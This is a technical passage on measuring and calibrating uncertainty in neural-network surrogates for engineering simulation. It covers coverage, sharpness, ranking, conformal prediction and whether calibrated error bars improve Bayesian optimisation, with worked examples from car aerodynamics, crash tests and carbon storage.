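Even random error bars can pass a coverage check. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the true results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. For each input, the model returns a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails, whose width is the absolute value of a normal random number unrelated to the input. Over many inputs, the model's intervals have exactly the right coverage at every level, because the ratio of two independent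 normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution.

Levi and colleagues sort the held-back cases by the size of their error bars, σ, split them into groups, and compare the typical σ in each group with the group's root mean square error. Random error bars fail this test because σ differs between groups while the errors are roughly the same size. A constant σ can still pass, so they also report the standard deviation of σ divided by its mean, which is zero when every case has the same σ.

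### Sharpness

Sharpness is the average size of the error bars,

sharpness = (1/N) Σ σ(xᵢ),

and a smaller value is better if the error bars are calibrated. With σ = 17 for all ten cars, it is 17 counts. With σ = 3 for the nine cars that surrogate B predicts well and σ = 53 for the tenth, it is 8 counts, and the z-RMS is still 1. The chance of exceeding the drag limit is now 5% for each of the nine and 46% for the tenth, so the engineer can go ahead with the nine and simulate the tenth.

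No real σ(x) matches each error this exactly, but the example shows why calibration alone doesn't make error bars useful. Nemani and colleagues warn that a model that overestimates its uncertainty makes overly conservative predictions and loses much of its value.

### Ranking

The usual measure of ranking is Spearman's rank correlation between σ(xᵢ) and |eᵢ|. If no two values are equal, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)),

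where dᵢ is the difference between case i's rank by σ and its rank by error. Suppose four cars have σ values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 counts and errors of 1, 5, 3 and 12. The middle two are in the wrong order, so Σ dᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. Multiplying every σ by ten would leave ρ unchanged, so badly calibrated error bars can still rank errors well.

Even a correct σ(x) will not reach ρ = 1, because a prediction with a large σ may happen to be nearly right (*Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, 2020).

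Another measure tests how well σ picks out the cases to simulate. The engineer removes cases one by one, starting with the largest σ, as if sending them to the simulator, and plots the average error of the rest. A second curve shows the best possible order, which removes the cases with the largest actual errors first. Both curves are divided by the starting error, and the area between them is called the area under the sparsification error curve, or AUSE. It is 0 when σ gives the best possible order. With surrogate B, removing only the tenth car cuts the root mean square error from 17 counts to 3, but a constant σ gives no reason to remove that car first.

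A correct error estimate can also have a poor ranking score if the noise is the same at every input. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) generated such data in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*. Even the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59, because the correct σ was constant and the errors differed only by chance.

They advise against using the rank correlation between σ and the size of the error, partly because it was close to zero on data whose noise varied strongly with the input, even when σ came from the true distribution. That result is doubtful. For their noise pattern, the correlation between log σ and the log of the error's size works out at 0.63, so the rank correlation should be well above zero.

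### Response to unfamiliar inputs

When a surrogate meets an unfamiliar kind of design, its errors usually grow, and σ(x) should grow in proportion. Tangsali and colleagues measure this with a growth ratio,

growth ratio = (σ_new/σ_old) / (E_new/E_old),

where σ is the average error bar, E is the root mean square error, and "old" and "new" refer to familiar and unfamiliar designs. If the typical error doubles from 8 to 16 counts while σ rises from 8 to 12, the growth ratio is 0.75. Error bars that were right for the familiar cars are now too small by a quarter.

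An engineer may also want to use σ to detect unfamiliar designs. The score for this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar design has a larger average σ than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If two unfamiliar estates have average σ values of 9 and 12, and two familiar fastbacks have 8 and 10, the estate has the larger σ in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

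### Recalibration with one scale factor

If the error bars are too small by roughly the same factor everywhere, an engineer can multiply them all by one number. The natural choice is the z-RMS on held-back data,

s = √[(1/n) Σ (eᵢ/σ(xᵢ))²],

where n is the number of cases held back for this purpose. For the three cars with ratios 1, 2 and 3, s is 2.2, and the error bars grow from 2, 3 and 3 counts to 4.3, 6.5 and 6.5. Levi and colleagues choose the factor that makes the held-back results most probable, which gives the same formula when the errors are normal. On data from image recognition, it reduced miscalibration as well as a much more complex method did.

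The z-RMS on the cases used to fit s is then 1 by construction, so the engineer needs other cases to test the result. Multiplying by s doesn't change the ranking or the growth ratio. It doesn't help a model that gives every input the same σ.

### Split conformal prediction

The scale factor gives correct intervals only if the errors follow roughly the distribution that the engineer assumes, usually a normal one. Split conformal prediction avoids that assumption by using the held-back errors directly. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the steps, here for 99 held-back cars and a target of 90%:

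1. Train the surrogate on the other cars.
2. Compute its absolute error on each of the 99 held-back cars.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take number k, where k is the target times n + 1, rounded up. Here k = 0.9 × 100 = 90.
4. For a new car, use the interval μ(x) ± q, where q is the 90th smallest error.

If the 90th smallest error is 14 counts, a prediction of 0.285 becomes an interval from 0.271 to 0.299.

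The interval contains the new car's true drag with a probability of at least 90%. When the new car's error is sorted with the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 90 of them it is no larger than q. If no two errors are equal, the probability exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so here it is at most 91%.

The argument needs only one assumption, exchangeability: every ordering of the 99 held-back cars and the new car is equally likely. This holds if they are all random draws from the same source. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee does not depend on the surrogate being correct. A poor surrogate has larger errors on the held-back cars and so gets wider intervals. With fewer than nine held-back cases, k is larger than n, and no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

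This version gives every car the same interval width, like the constant σ. The usual way to vary the width is to divide each held-back error by its σ(x) before sorting. The interval for a new car is then μ(x) ± qσ(x), which is wider where σ(x) is larger. The method works with any σ(x), including one from a second network that predicts errors. According to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), such a network has no guarantee of its own, and the conformal step supplies one. However, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the guarantee holds even if σ(x) is random noise, in which case the intervals are valid on average but their widths don't show which predictions are less reliable.

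The guarantee also holds only on average over cars, not for each car. Suppose 90% of the cars are fastbacks and 10% are estates. Intervals that always contain the true value for fastbacks and never for estates have 90% coverage, which satisfies the guarantee.

No method can remove this weakness without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that any method guaranteeing coverage at each individual input, whatever the data look like, must return infinitely wide intervals. They then consider a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. Using 99.5% intervals for every case achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, that group misses only 5% of the time. They prove that no method can do essentially better. With normal errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

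Engineers can get more reliable error estimates for a group they name in advance, such as estate cars, by holding back some cars from that group and calibrating on those alone. Conformal prediction already works well for cars that resemble the held-back ones. In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), the intervals for the drag coefficient of the *DrivAerML* cars had coverage close to the 90% target. The paper proposes adding a separate score for how far a new shape is from the calibration cars, because conformal prediction does not detect unfamiliar shapes.

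### How little a small sample can verify

A coverage measurement is itself uncertain. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, show that if a model is perfect and its intervals should cover a share p of the results, the coverage measured on N independent cases has variance

p(1 − p)/N.

When 90% intervals are tested on 20 cases, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A model whose true coverage is 90% has a 13% chance of covering 16 cases or fewer, which would make its coverage appear to be 80% or lower. An overconfident model whose true coverage is 80% has a 21% chance of covering 18 or more, which would make its coverage appear to be at least 90%. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point requires 900 cases.

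Recalibration has the same problem. If the errors are normal, the scale factor s estimated from n cases has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 16% for 20 cases and 7% for 100. Foldager and colleagues point out that with so little data, recalibration can make a good model's error bars worse.

The conformal guarantee holds for any number of held-back cases, but only on average over the possible sets of them. An engineer has only one set, which may happen to contain cars that are unusually easy to predict. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the resulting coverage, which for 99 cases and a 90% target is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 points. They suggest about 1,000 held-back cases, which usually gives true coverage between 88% and 92%. Few projects can afford that many crash simulations or tests of a new adhesive.

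When a surrogate predicts whole fields, its test results can look like stronger evidence than they are. A single car provides pressure errors at millions of surface points, but errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated. A test on seven cars therefore provides only seven cases for judging how the surrogate will perform on new designs. Tangsali and colleagues account for this by resampling whole cars, not points, when they compute confidence intervals.

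### NVIDIA's comparison: data and methods

Tangsali and colleagues (2026) tested all four properties on three kinds of engineering simulation. For the *DrivAerStar* car data, they trained the networks on 3,252 fastbacks, used 100 others to fit the scale factors, and tested on 100 new cars of each body style. The networks predicted the pressure and the three components of air friction at each point of the surface, and a program computed the drag from these predictions.

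The aerofoil data were two-dimensional simulations of the flow around wing sections. Tangsali and colleagues trained on 645 cases in which the wing met the air at angles between −2.5° and 12.5°. They kept 159 cases from the same range for recalibration and tested on 196 cases at angles up to about 2.5° beyond either end of that range. The crash data came from 150 simulations of one car body, in which the thickness of 33 front parts varied by up to 20% either way. They used 135 simulations for training, eight for validation and recalibration, and seven for the final test.

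They compared three methods, using the same underlying network for all three within each dataset. The first, a Gaussian process head, fitted a Gaussian process to the network's features and added the learned residual variance. The second was dropout, with rates learned in training and 20 passes per prediction, or 32 for the crashes. The third was an ensemble of five networks, which they tested only on the cars.

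### Coverage and ranking on cars

The raw error bars were too small for all three methods, even on fastbacks. The table shows the share of surface points whose true values fell inside the 95% intervals, before and after recalibration on the 100 fastbacks.

| Method | z-RMS, raw (fastbacks) | Coverage, raw (fastbacks) | Recalibrated: fastbacks | Recalibrated: notchbacks | Recalibrated: estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
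| Gaussian process head | 1.25 | 90% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Ensemble of five | 3.05 | 68% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Dropout | 4.27 | 51% | 95% | 93% | 93% |

The Gaussian process head had the best raw intervals because of its residual term, which training fits directly to the errors. The part of σ that measures distance from the training data was only about a tenth of the total. Ensembles and dropout had no residual term in this study, so their error bars contained only disagreement between predictions. That disagreement was much too small to serve as an error bar here and would have badly misled an engineer without held-back cars. The comparison does not show that a Gaussian process measures model uncertainty better.

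After recalibration, the three methods were almost equal on fastbacks, and the ensemble kept its coverage best on the other body styles. The Gaussian process head still scored best on all three body styles by average Gaussian likelihood loss, which combines accuracy, calibration and sharpness. Nix and Weigend minimised the same loss in training.

The next table gives the ranking and detection scores. The rank correlation is between σ and the error at points on the same car. The AUSE comes from ranking whole cars.

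| Method | Rank correlation (fastbacks) | AUSE (fastbacks) | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estates | Growth ratio, estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process head | 0.73 | 0.022 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Dropout | 0.56 | 0.041 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

Dropout had the worst raw coverage, but its error bars were still useful for ranking errors. All three methods gave large error bars at the rear edge of the roof and the nearby pillars, where the pressure errors were largest. A designer could use any of them to see which parts of a predicted pressure map to distrust.

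None of the methods could tell notchbacks from fastbacks. This did little harm, because the pressure errors on notchbacks were only about 4% to 5% larger. The ensemble was the best at detecting estates, but its pressure error on them grew by 35% while its σ grew by only 11%. An engineer could therefore learn from an ensemble that an estate is unfamiliar to the network and still underestimate the pressure error.

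### Aerofoils outside the training range

The aerofoils show how badly recalibration can fail outside the training range. At angles within that range, the raw error bars were nearly right, with a z-RMS (the root-mean-square ratio of error to stated σ) of 1.09 for the Gaussian process head and 1.18 for dropout. Beyond it, even after recalibration at the familiar angles, the z-RMS was 4.7 for the Gaussian process head and 2.0 for dropout. An engineer who had checked the model only within the training range would have had no reason to expect this.

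Dropout's smaller figure is not clearly an advantage, because its predictions were already less accurate than the Gaussian process model's at familiar angles. Dropout's average prediction error rose only from 18% to 19%, whereas the Gaussian process model's rose from 8.5% to 15%.

The growth ratios of 0.70 and 0.77 would on their own suggest errors only about 1.4 and 1.3 times σ. The z-RMS values are much higher, probably because σ stayed very small at some points where the error became large, and dividing the error by a tiny σ gives a huge ratio. An average growth ratio can obscure such points.

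The Gaussian process head was still good at detecting the unfamiliar angles. Its distance-based part alone had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for dropout. This σ would work well for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but it was far too small to use in threshold decisions.

### Crash simulations

In the crash tests, engineers care about how far the structure moves into the space around the driver and passenger. Tangsali and colleagues measured this at 185 points. Dropout's typical error was 30.5 mm, about the same as a plain network's, while the Gaussian process model's was 59.5 mm. Before recalibration, the 95% intervals contained 46% of the true values for dropout and 83% for the Gaussian process model. Recalibration on eight runs raised this to 98% for dropout, with an average σ of 32 mm, and 93% for the Gaussian process model, with an average σ of 50 mm.

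Despite these averages, the error estimates failed on the most difficult designs. In two of the seven test runs, the structure sprang back strongly after the impact. The Gaussian process model's error was 3.5 times as large on these two runs as on the other five, but its σ was the same. Dropout's error was 1.8 times as large, and its σ was smaller. Both designs lay within the range of thicknesses used for training, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged them. Seven runs are too few to tell how common such cases are.

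Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, ranked dropout and ensembles in the opposite order. The study simulated a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier, with two part thicknesses as the design variables, and used 85 simulations for training and held back five. For one point on the front of the beam, intervals of ±2σ around the predicted position contained the true position at 100% of the time steps with dropout, but at only 42% with an ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, with an average error of 2.9% compared with 4.5% for dropout.

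In two of the five runs, nine of the ten networks gave almost the same wrong answer. The intervals were 2.4 mm and 3.7 mm wide and missed the truth at about 95% of the time steps, because disagreement between networks can't measure an error they share. In the other three runs, one badly trained network widened the intervals, which then contained the truth at about two thirds of the time steps. Those three beams also had steel thicker than 2.6 mm, the upper end of the stated design range, so the networks' unfamiliarity with such beams may explain part of the widening.

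Different dropout rates may explain part of the conflict with NVIDIA's results. Chavare started at 10% and Tangsali and colleagues at 5%, and higher rates give a wider spread. Dropout's 100% coverage is also above the intended 95%, and five runs are too few to tell whether its intervals were right or merely wide. Both studies are consistent with Chavare's advice to measure calibration on each problem rather than rely on a method's reputation.

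### Drag and solver review

Good error bars for the pressure at each point don't guarantee a good error bar for the drag, which is a weighted sum over the whole surface. Suppose the sum has 10,000 equally weighted points with the same σ. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the σ of the sum is 100 times that of one point. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is 10,000 times that of one point. The error bar for the drag therefore depends on the correlations between the errors, which the σ at each point doesn't measure.

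Tangsali and colleagues computed the drag σ for the ensemble and for dropout using two methods. One treated all the errors as independent, and the other computed the drag from each ensemble member's or dropout pass's complete field and took the spread. The second method gave a σ 15 to 22 times larger for the ensemble but only about 1.1 times larger for dropout. They could not use it for the Gaussian process head, because their version returns only a separate σ for each point.

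In both calculations, the link between the drag σ and the actual drag error was too inconsistent to rank the methods. One reason is that small changes in the pressure and friction errors can reorder the cars by drag error. Another is that a surrogate may overestimate or underestimate every car's drag by a similar amount, and a σ that varies from car to car can't reveal that. The surrogates ranked the cars by drag itself much better. The rank correlation between predicted and true drag was at least 0.86 for every body style, in three training runs each of the Gaussian process and dropout models.

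Tangsali and colleagues also tested whether error bars help decide which cars to send back to the simulator. They ranked the cars by average pressure σ, removed the most uncertain ones, and measured the pressure error of the rest. The error fell, but they call the improvement modest. The AUSE for pressure was between 0.013 and 0.037 for every method and body style, so the ranking was close to the best possible. The cars' average pressure errors probably did not differ much, so even a perfect ranking would have gained little. The same approach brought a larger gain in Westermann and Evins' building model.

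## Whether better calibration improves the search

An engineer who compares one predicted drag with a fixed limit needs an error bar of roughly the right size. Researchers disagree about whether a search needs one too. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Deshpande and Kuleshov recalibrated the surrogate after every evaluation and found better designs in fewer steps. Foldager and colleagues ran 1,000 searches with each of four surrogates and found that recalibration generally didn't help. Koratikere and Leifsson built a search around a neural network with no error bars, and the search beat established methods on most of their test problems.

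### The argument for calibration

An overconfident surrogate keeps a search out of unexplored regions, and error bars that are too narrow or too wide also make the calculated expected improvement wrong. Deshpande and Kuleshov conclude that it is "better to be calibrated than sharp".

They support this with a theorem about scores that are never negative and either only rise or only fall as the result increases. Expected improvement is the average of one such score. If the model is calibrated, the average score it predicts over many designs equals the average score those designs achieve. This doesn't help much in choosing between designs, because a surrogate that predicts the same overall spread of results for every design also meets the theorem's condition, and a search can learn nothing from it.

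The proof also requires more than correct coverage. Suppose half of all adhesive recipes are weak, with true strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half are strong, with true strengths spread evenly from 10 to 20. The model predicts an even spread from 0 to 2 for each weak recipe and from 0 to 20 for each strong one. Coverage is then perfect at every level, with half the results below the predicted median and 90% below the predicted 90th percentile. But the true average strength is 7.75, while the model's average is 5.5. The proof rules out such cases by assuming that whenever the model gives a recipe a 30% chance of exceeding some strength, 30% of such recipes do exceed it, and likewise for every strength and every probability, which a few dozen results can't establish.

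### Recalibrating inside the loop

Deshpande and Kuleshov add a recalibration step that needs no extra true evaluations:

1. Leave out one result, fit the surrogate to the others, and record the probability that it gives to a value as low as the one left out, or lower. Do this for every result in turn.
2. Compare these stated probabilities with what happened. If 30% of the left-out results fall below the surrogate's 10% level, the error bars are too narrow.
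3. Fit a small second model that converts stated probabilities into observed shares.
4. Use the conversion to widen or narrow σ(x), score the candidates, and run the next true evaluation.

With 30 results, this takes 30 extra fits per round, which add little time compared with a crash simulation or a week in the laboratory. They also tried a version that predicts later results from earlier ones.

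Recalibration converts stated probabilities in the same way for every design. If the surrogate's predictions are normal distributions, the corrected upper limit at a given level is μ(x) + β′σ(x), with the same β′ for every candidate. For a search that uses the upper confidence bound, recalibration therefore amounts to choosing β from the data after each evaluation. It can't correct a σ that is too small for one candidate but accurate for the rest.

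### A search that never looks where the optimum lies

The clearest example in favour of recalibration is a search for the minimum of the Forrester function, a standard test curve with one input between 0 and 1. The curve has a shallow dip near 0.2, where its value is about −1, and a deep one near 0.8, where it is about −6. Deshpande and Kuleshov started a Gaussian process with three points, none between 0.6 and 0.9, and it predicted an almost constant value in that gap, with narrow intervals. The ordinary confidence-bound search never tested the gap and stayed at the shallow dip. With recalibration, the intervals widened at step 12, and the search tested the gap and found the deep minimum.

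Over five runs, the recalibrated search reached −4.98 on average, and the ordinary search reached −0.99. These averages are consistent with four of the recalibrated runs finding the deep minimum and one missing it.

Two details make the example less persuasive. Twelve evenly spaced tests would have put three points in the gap without any surrogate. Passing the results through a simple nonlinear formula before fitting the Gaussian process also let the search find the deep minimum in all five runs without recalibration, so improving the model of the curve worked better than correcting the error bars.

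### Results on larger problems

Gains on other test functions were smaller and less certain. On the Ackley function with two inputs, whose minimum is 0, the recalibrated search reached 6.0 on average, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary search. An ensemble of five Gaussian processes also averaged 6.0. On the Alpine function with ten inputs, the averages were 12.5 with recalibration and 15.5 without.

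Deshpande and Kuleshov then tested recalibration on seven more functions, five times each, and it won 23 of the 35 runs. Chance alone would produce that many wins less than 5% of the time, although their scoring rule counts some ties as wins. Recalibration did worse on a function with many sharp edges, which a Gaussian process models badly. These seven tests used the probability of improvement, a rule that few people use.

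They also searched for good training settings for other machine-learning models. For one image classifier, the recalibrated search found a lower error in about half as many steps, but it made no difference on a second set of images. They report that the benefit shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

One weakness of leave-one-out recalibration is that the results so far come mostly from promising regions, so they aren't a fair sample of the designs that the search might test next. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, designed a method for data of this kind. It divides the stated probabilities into bands, keeps a correction for each band, and updates the corrections after every result. They prove that the coverage approaches the stated level in the long run even if an opponent picks the data, and that the forecasts don't become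 much less accurate than the original ones.

The bound on the calibration error becomes useful only after far more results than most searches collect. Ignoring constant factors, it is 1/(ε√T) after T results, where ε is the tolerated error. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 1 after 100 results, which rules nothing out, and falls to 0.1 only after 10,000. The case for using the method in a search therefore depends on the experiments. In the table, lower values are better, and brackets show standard errors over five runs.

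| Function | Inputs | Ordinary search | With online recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 2 | 9.9 (3.5) | 8.3 (3.4) |
| Six-hump camel | 2 | −0.38 (0.15) | −1.03 (0.00) |
| Ackley | 10 | 14.6 (0.6) | 10.9 (2.3) |
| Alpine | 10 | 13.9 (1.8) | 12.2 (1.6) |

Recalibration gave the better average on all four functions, but the difference is clear only on the six-hump camel function. On the other three, the difference is less than twice its standard error. All these searches used Gaussian processes, so they are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

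### A thousand searches per surrogate

Foldager and colleagues ran a much larger test that included neural networks. They drew ten test functions for each number of inputs from one to ten and searched each function from ten random starts. Every search began with ten random designs and chose 90 more by expected improvement, using noisy evaluations of the function. The surrogates were a Gaussian process, a deep ensemble, a random forest (a set of decision trees whose disagreement serves as the error bar) and a mean-field Bayesian network, which treats every weight as independent.

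To measure calibration, they compared the predicted and actual shares of results at 20 confidence levels on 1,000 separate designs, then averaged the squared gaps. A typical gap of 10 percentage points gives an error of 0.01. The table shows each surrogate's calibration error after training on 100 random designs. Regret is the gap to the optimum after the last evaluation, measured in standard deviations of the function.

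| Surrogate | Calibration error | Final regret | Correlation between the two | Final regret with recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.003 | 0.0013 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.004 | 0.0022 | 0.07 | 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.005 | 0.032 | −0.04 | 0.040 |
| Mean-field network | 0.089 | 0.56 | −0.23 | 0.59 |
| Random choice, no surrogate | – | 0.30 | – | – |

Across all searches, calibration error and regret had a correlation of 0.28, so searches with badly calibrated surrogates tended to find worse designs. Within individual types of surrogate, the correlation disappeared or, for the mean-field network, became negative. The overall correlation probably comes mostly from that network, which was badly calibrated and also did worse than choosing designs at random. Foldager and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than its calibration.

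The lack of correlation within each type is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. The Gaussian process searches ended on average within about a thousandth of a standard deviation of the optimum, which left hardly any regret for calibration to explain. The searches also covered 100 functions of very different difficulty, which can hide a modest effect.

Their other experiment tests calibration more directly. At every step they multiplied σ(x) by a constant between 0.01 and 100 and recorded the regret. All the surrogates were best calibrated with a constant somewhat above 1, so they had been slightly overconfident. But the Gaussian process and the ensemble had the lowest regret with their original error bars. Moderate rescaling made little difference, and regret rose steeply only when the calibration error passed about 0.08.

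A calibration error of 0.08 is extreme. If a surrogate's predictions are too high as often as too low but its error bars have shrunk to nothing, half the results fall below the predicted quantile at every level p. The gap at level p is then |0.5 − p|, and its square averages 1/12, or 0.083, over all levels. Infinitely wide error bars give the same figure. The regret therefore rose steeply only when the size of the error bars had become almost meaningless or the predictions themselves were biased. The mean-field network must have had biased predictions, because its calibration error on the data from its own searches was 0.119, above 0.083.

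At the same calibration error, overconfident surrogates found better designs than underconfident ones. Foldager and colleagues attribute this to expected improvement, which behaves more like random search as the error bars widen. An overconfident search at least refines the good designs it has already found.

Recalibration improved the calibration of every surrogate in these experiments, but it did not produce better designs. With the Gaussian process, the calibration error on search data fell from 0.017 to 0.012, yet the regret summed over all steps rose from 6.8 to 8.9. In another experiment, a search for good training settings for a small network that reads handwritten digits, recalibration slightly reduced the regret of the ensemble and the random forest, though the reductions could be due to chance. It also worsened the calibration of the ensemble and the Gaussian process on separate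 test data, as can easily happen with so few results to learn from. If the only aim is a better balance between exploring and exploiting, the paper suggests tuning the acquisition function's exploration setting instead.

### Why the two sides got different results

Much of the conflict probably arises because the searches started with different amounts of data. Deshpande and Kuleshov usually began with three to five points, and Foldager and colleagues with ten. Deshpande and Kuleshov also varied this number on the Forrester function. The table gives the area under the curve of the best result so far, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible value and smaller numbers mean a faster search.

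| Starting points | Ordinary search | Recalibrated search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.0817 | 0.0825 |

The benefit disappeared with ten points, and also with four points when these were spread more evenly instead of drawn at random.

Recalibration helped most when the surrogate was plainly wrong. With a kernel that can only fit straight lines, recalibration improved the expected-improvement search's score on the Forrester curve from 1.0 to 0.52. With the same kernel and the confidence bound, the score was 1.0 with or without recalibration.

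Ten points that cover a one-input curve well would cover a 20-input space very thinly. A laboratory that can afford only 25 tests of a recipe with many ingredients may therefore be closer to the conditions that Deshpande and Kuleshov studied. However, they found smaller gains with more inputs, and five runs per task are too few to show whether gains that small are real.

### A search with no error bars

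Koratikere and Leifsson question whether a search with many inputs needs σ(x) at all. Their method, SNBO, trains an ordinary network on the results so far and chooses the next design as follows:

1. Make thousands of copies of the best design so far and change a few randomly chosen inputs in each. With 100 inputs, about ten change.
2. Pick a small set of these candidates that lie far apart from each other.
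3. Predict the result for each candidate in the set and evaluate the best one.
4. Double the size of the changes after three improvements in a row, and halve it after a long run of failures. If it becomes very small, start again from new random designs.

Exploration comes from the random changes and the spacing, so the network only ranks the candidates. The tests compared SNBO with standard Bayesian optimisation using a Gaussian process, the infinitely wide network, TuRBO (a Gaussian process search confined to a box around the best design) and DYCORS, an older local search that, like SNBO, has no error bars. SNBO had the best median result on eight of nine standard test problems with 10 to 50 inputs. On most of the problems, it beat the best competing method's result with 40–60% fewer evaluations. The table gives medians over ten runs for some of the problems, and lower is better.

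| Problem | Inputs | SNBO | Best rival | Does the rival use error bars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 10 | 0.0007 | 1.84 (DYCORS) | No |
| Ackley | 50 | 0.23 | 3.03 (DYCORS) | No |
| Rastrigin | 50 | 4.5 | 175 (TuRBO) | Yes |
| Levy | 10 | 0.56 | 0.52 (infinitely wide network) | Yes |
| Levy | 50 | 0.91 | 6.5 (infinitely wide network) | Yes |
| Path for a rover | 100 | 7.55 | 7.03 (infinitely wide network) | Yes |
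| Running robot | 102 | −833 | −1,212 (infinitely wide network) | Yes |

Part of SNBO's large lead on Ackley and Rastrigin may come from how well these test functions suit its search method. The spacing rule in step 2 starts with the candidate farthest from the edges of the allowed range, and the standard forms of both functions have their optimum exactly in the centre. Rastrigin is also a sum of separate terms, one for each input, which suits a method that changes a few inputs at a time. Levy's optimum is slightly off centre, and SNBO's lead there was smaller.

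On the rover and the robot, the two problems closest to engineering practice, the infinitely wide network had a better median result than SNBO. Koratikere and Leifsson describe SNBO as only comparable to its rivals there, though it found the best single result on both problems and took far less computing time. They attribute its weaker results to the settings that control the size of the changes, which a user has to tune for each problem. Choosing β is difficult in a similar way.

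SNBO shows that a search can do well without error bars if something else makes it explore. It doesn't show that error bars are useless, because it also differs from competing methods in several other ways, such as searching near the best design instead of across the whole space, and ranking a list of candidates instead of maximising an acquisition function.

### Networks against Gaussian processes

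The most careful Bayesian methods, which should give the best error bars, do not always find the best designs. Li and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with six kinds of network surrogate and found that the ranking depended heavily on the problem. Networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo matched the Gaussian process on many of the synthetic functions and beat it on the Ackley function with ten inputs. Networks did much better than the Gaussian process on a pest-control problem with 25 inputs, each a choice between five options. The Gaussian process did best at choosing power and tilt settings for 15 mobile-phone towers and at tuning a lunar lander. With hundreds of inputs or more, the infinitely wide network usually won.

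Hybrid surrogates, which take μ(x) from one model and σ(x) from another, helped show whether the predictions or the error bars made the difference. On problems with few inputs, the Gaussian process did best with its own predictions and error bars. With more inputs, the best combination was the Monte Carlo network's predictions with the Gaussian process's error bars. The infinitely wide network's predictions with the Gaussian process's error bars also beat the full Gaussian process on a range of problems. Networks therefore seem to help a search mainly by predicting better. The infinitely wide network beat the Gaussian process on both predictions and error bars only on a problem with more than 6,000 inputs.

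Deep ensembles did poorly in these tests but nearly matched the Gaussian process in Foldager and colleagues' study. The biggest difference between the studies is in their tasks. Foldager and colleagues averaged results over functions with one objective and at most ten inputs, and evaluated 100 designs per search, one at a time. Li and colleagues single out ensembles for stopping at poor designs on two functions, each with two objectives, where the search chose five or ten designs at once.

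The acquisition functions differ too. Foldager and colleagues used the formula for expected improvement, which is above zero whenever σ(x) is. Li and colleagues estimated the average gain from samples. If a program takes those samples straight from five networks, and a candidate has a 10% chance of beating the best result, all five will predict no gain 59% of the time, and the candidate will score exactly zero. This is probably not the main cause, because ensembles of other sizes, including larger ones, did about as well. Using a smaller network design or other batch sizes also left the ranking mostly unchanged.

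Li and colleagues favour the explanation that the networks in an ensemble agree too much when trained on very few results, so the search doesn't explore. They tested this on a function with 200 inputs, giving the search 2,000 results to start with and 1,000 more as it went, and the ensemble did much better. Few engineers can run 3,000 crash simulations, but the result suggests that an ensemble is a safer choice when there are many results for each input, as in most of Foldager and colleagues' searches.

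The mean-field network in Foldager and colleagues' study did worse than random choice, while the Monte Carlo network in Li and colleagues' study matched a Gaussian process. Both are Bayesian neural networks, so that label is a poor guide to how a surrogate will perform.

### Storing carbon dioxide underground

In *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage Operations*, Fotias and Gaganis (2025) tested eight surrogates on a simulated reservoir. The task was to set how fast each well injects carbon dioxide or pumps out brine, so that storage continues without the pressure rising too far.

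In the smaller problem, with 16 inputs and 75 simulations, every surrogate led to a good schedule. Each schedule stored about 2.3 trillion cubic feet of gas, compared with 1.9 trillion under the original schedule and 2.45 trillion in theory. Dropout and the ensemble had the second and third best scores, and a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the worst. With total storage as a second objective, dropout and the ensemble came last, because both had moved towards higher injection rates that the reservoir couldn't sustain.

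The larger problem had 961 inputs and four objectives. Over eight repeated searches of about 600 simulations each, the Gaussian process had the best average, and all the others levelled off well below it. From the results of Li and colleagues, an engineer would have expected the networks to win. The number of inputs probably overstates the difficulty, because the simulator cuts any pumping rate that would break a pressure limit, so many different settings produce the same result.

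The methods that came closest to exact Bayesian inference took much longer to train and gave no consistent advantage. Fotias and Gaganis did not tune each network's settings thoroughly, so a better-tuned network might have done better. Like Li and colleagues, they compared only the designs that the searches found, so neither study shows directly whether better calibration would have helped.

### What a search needs from an error bar

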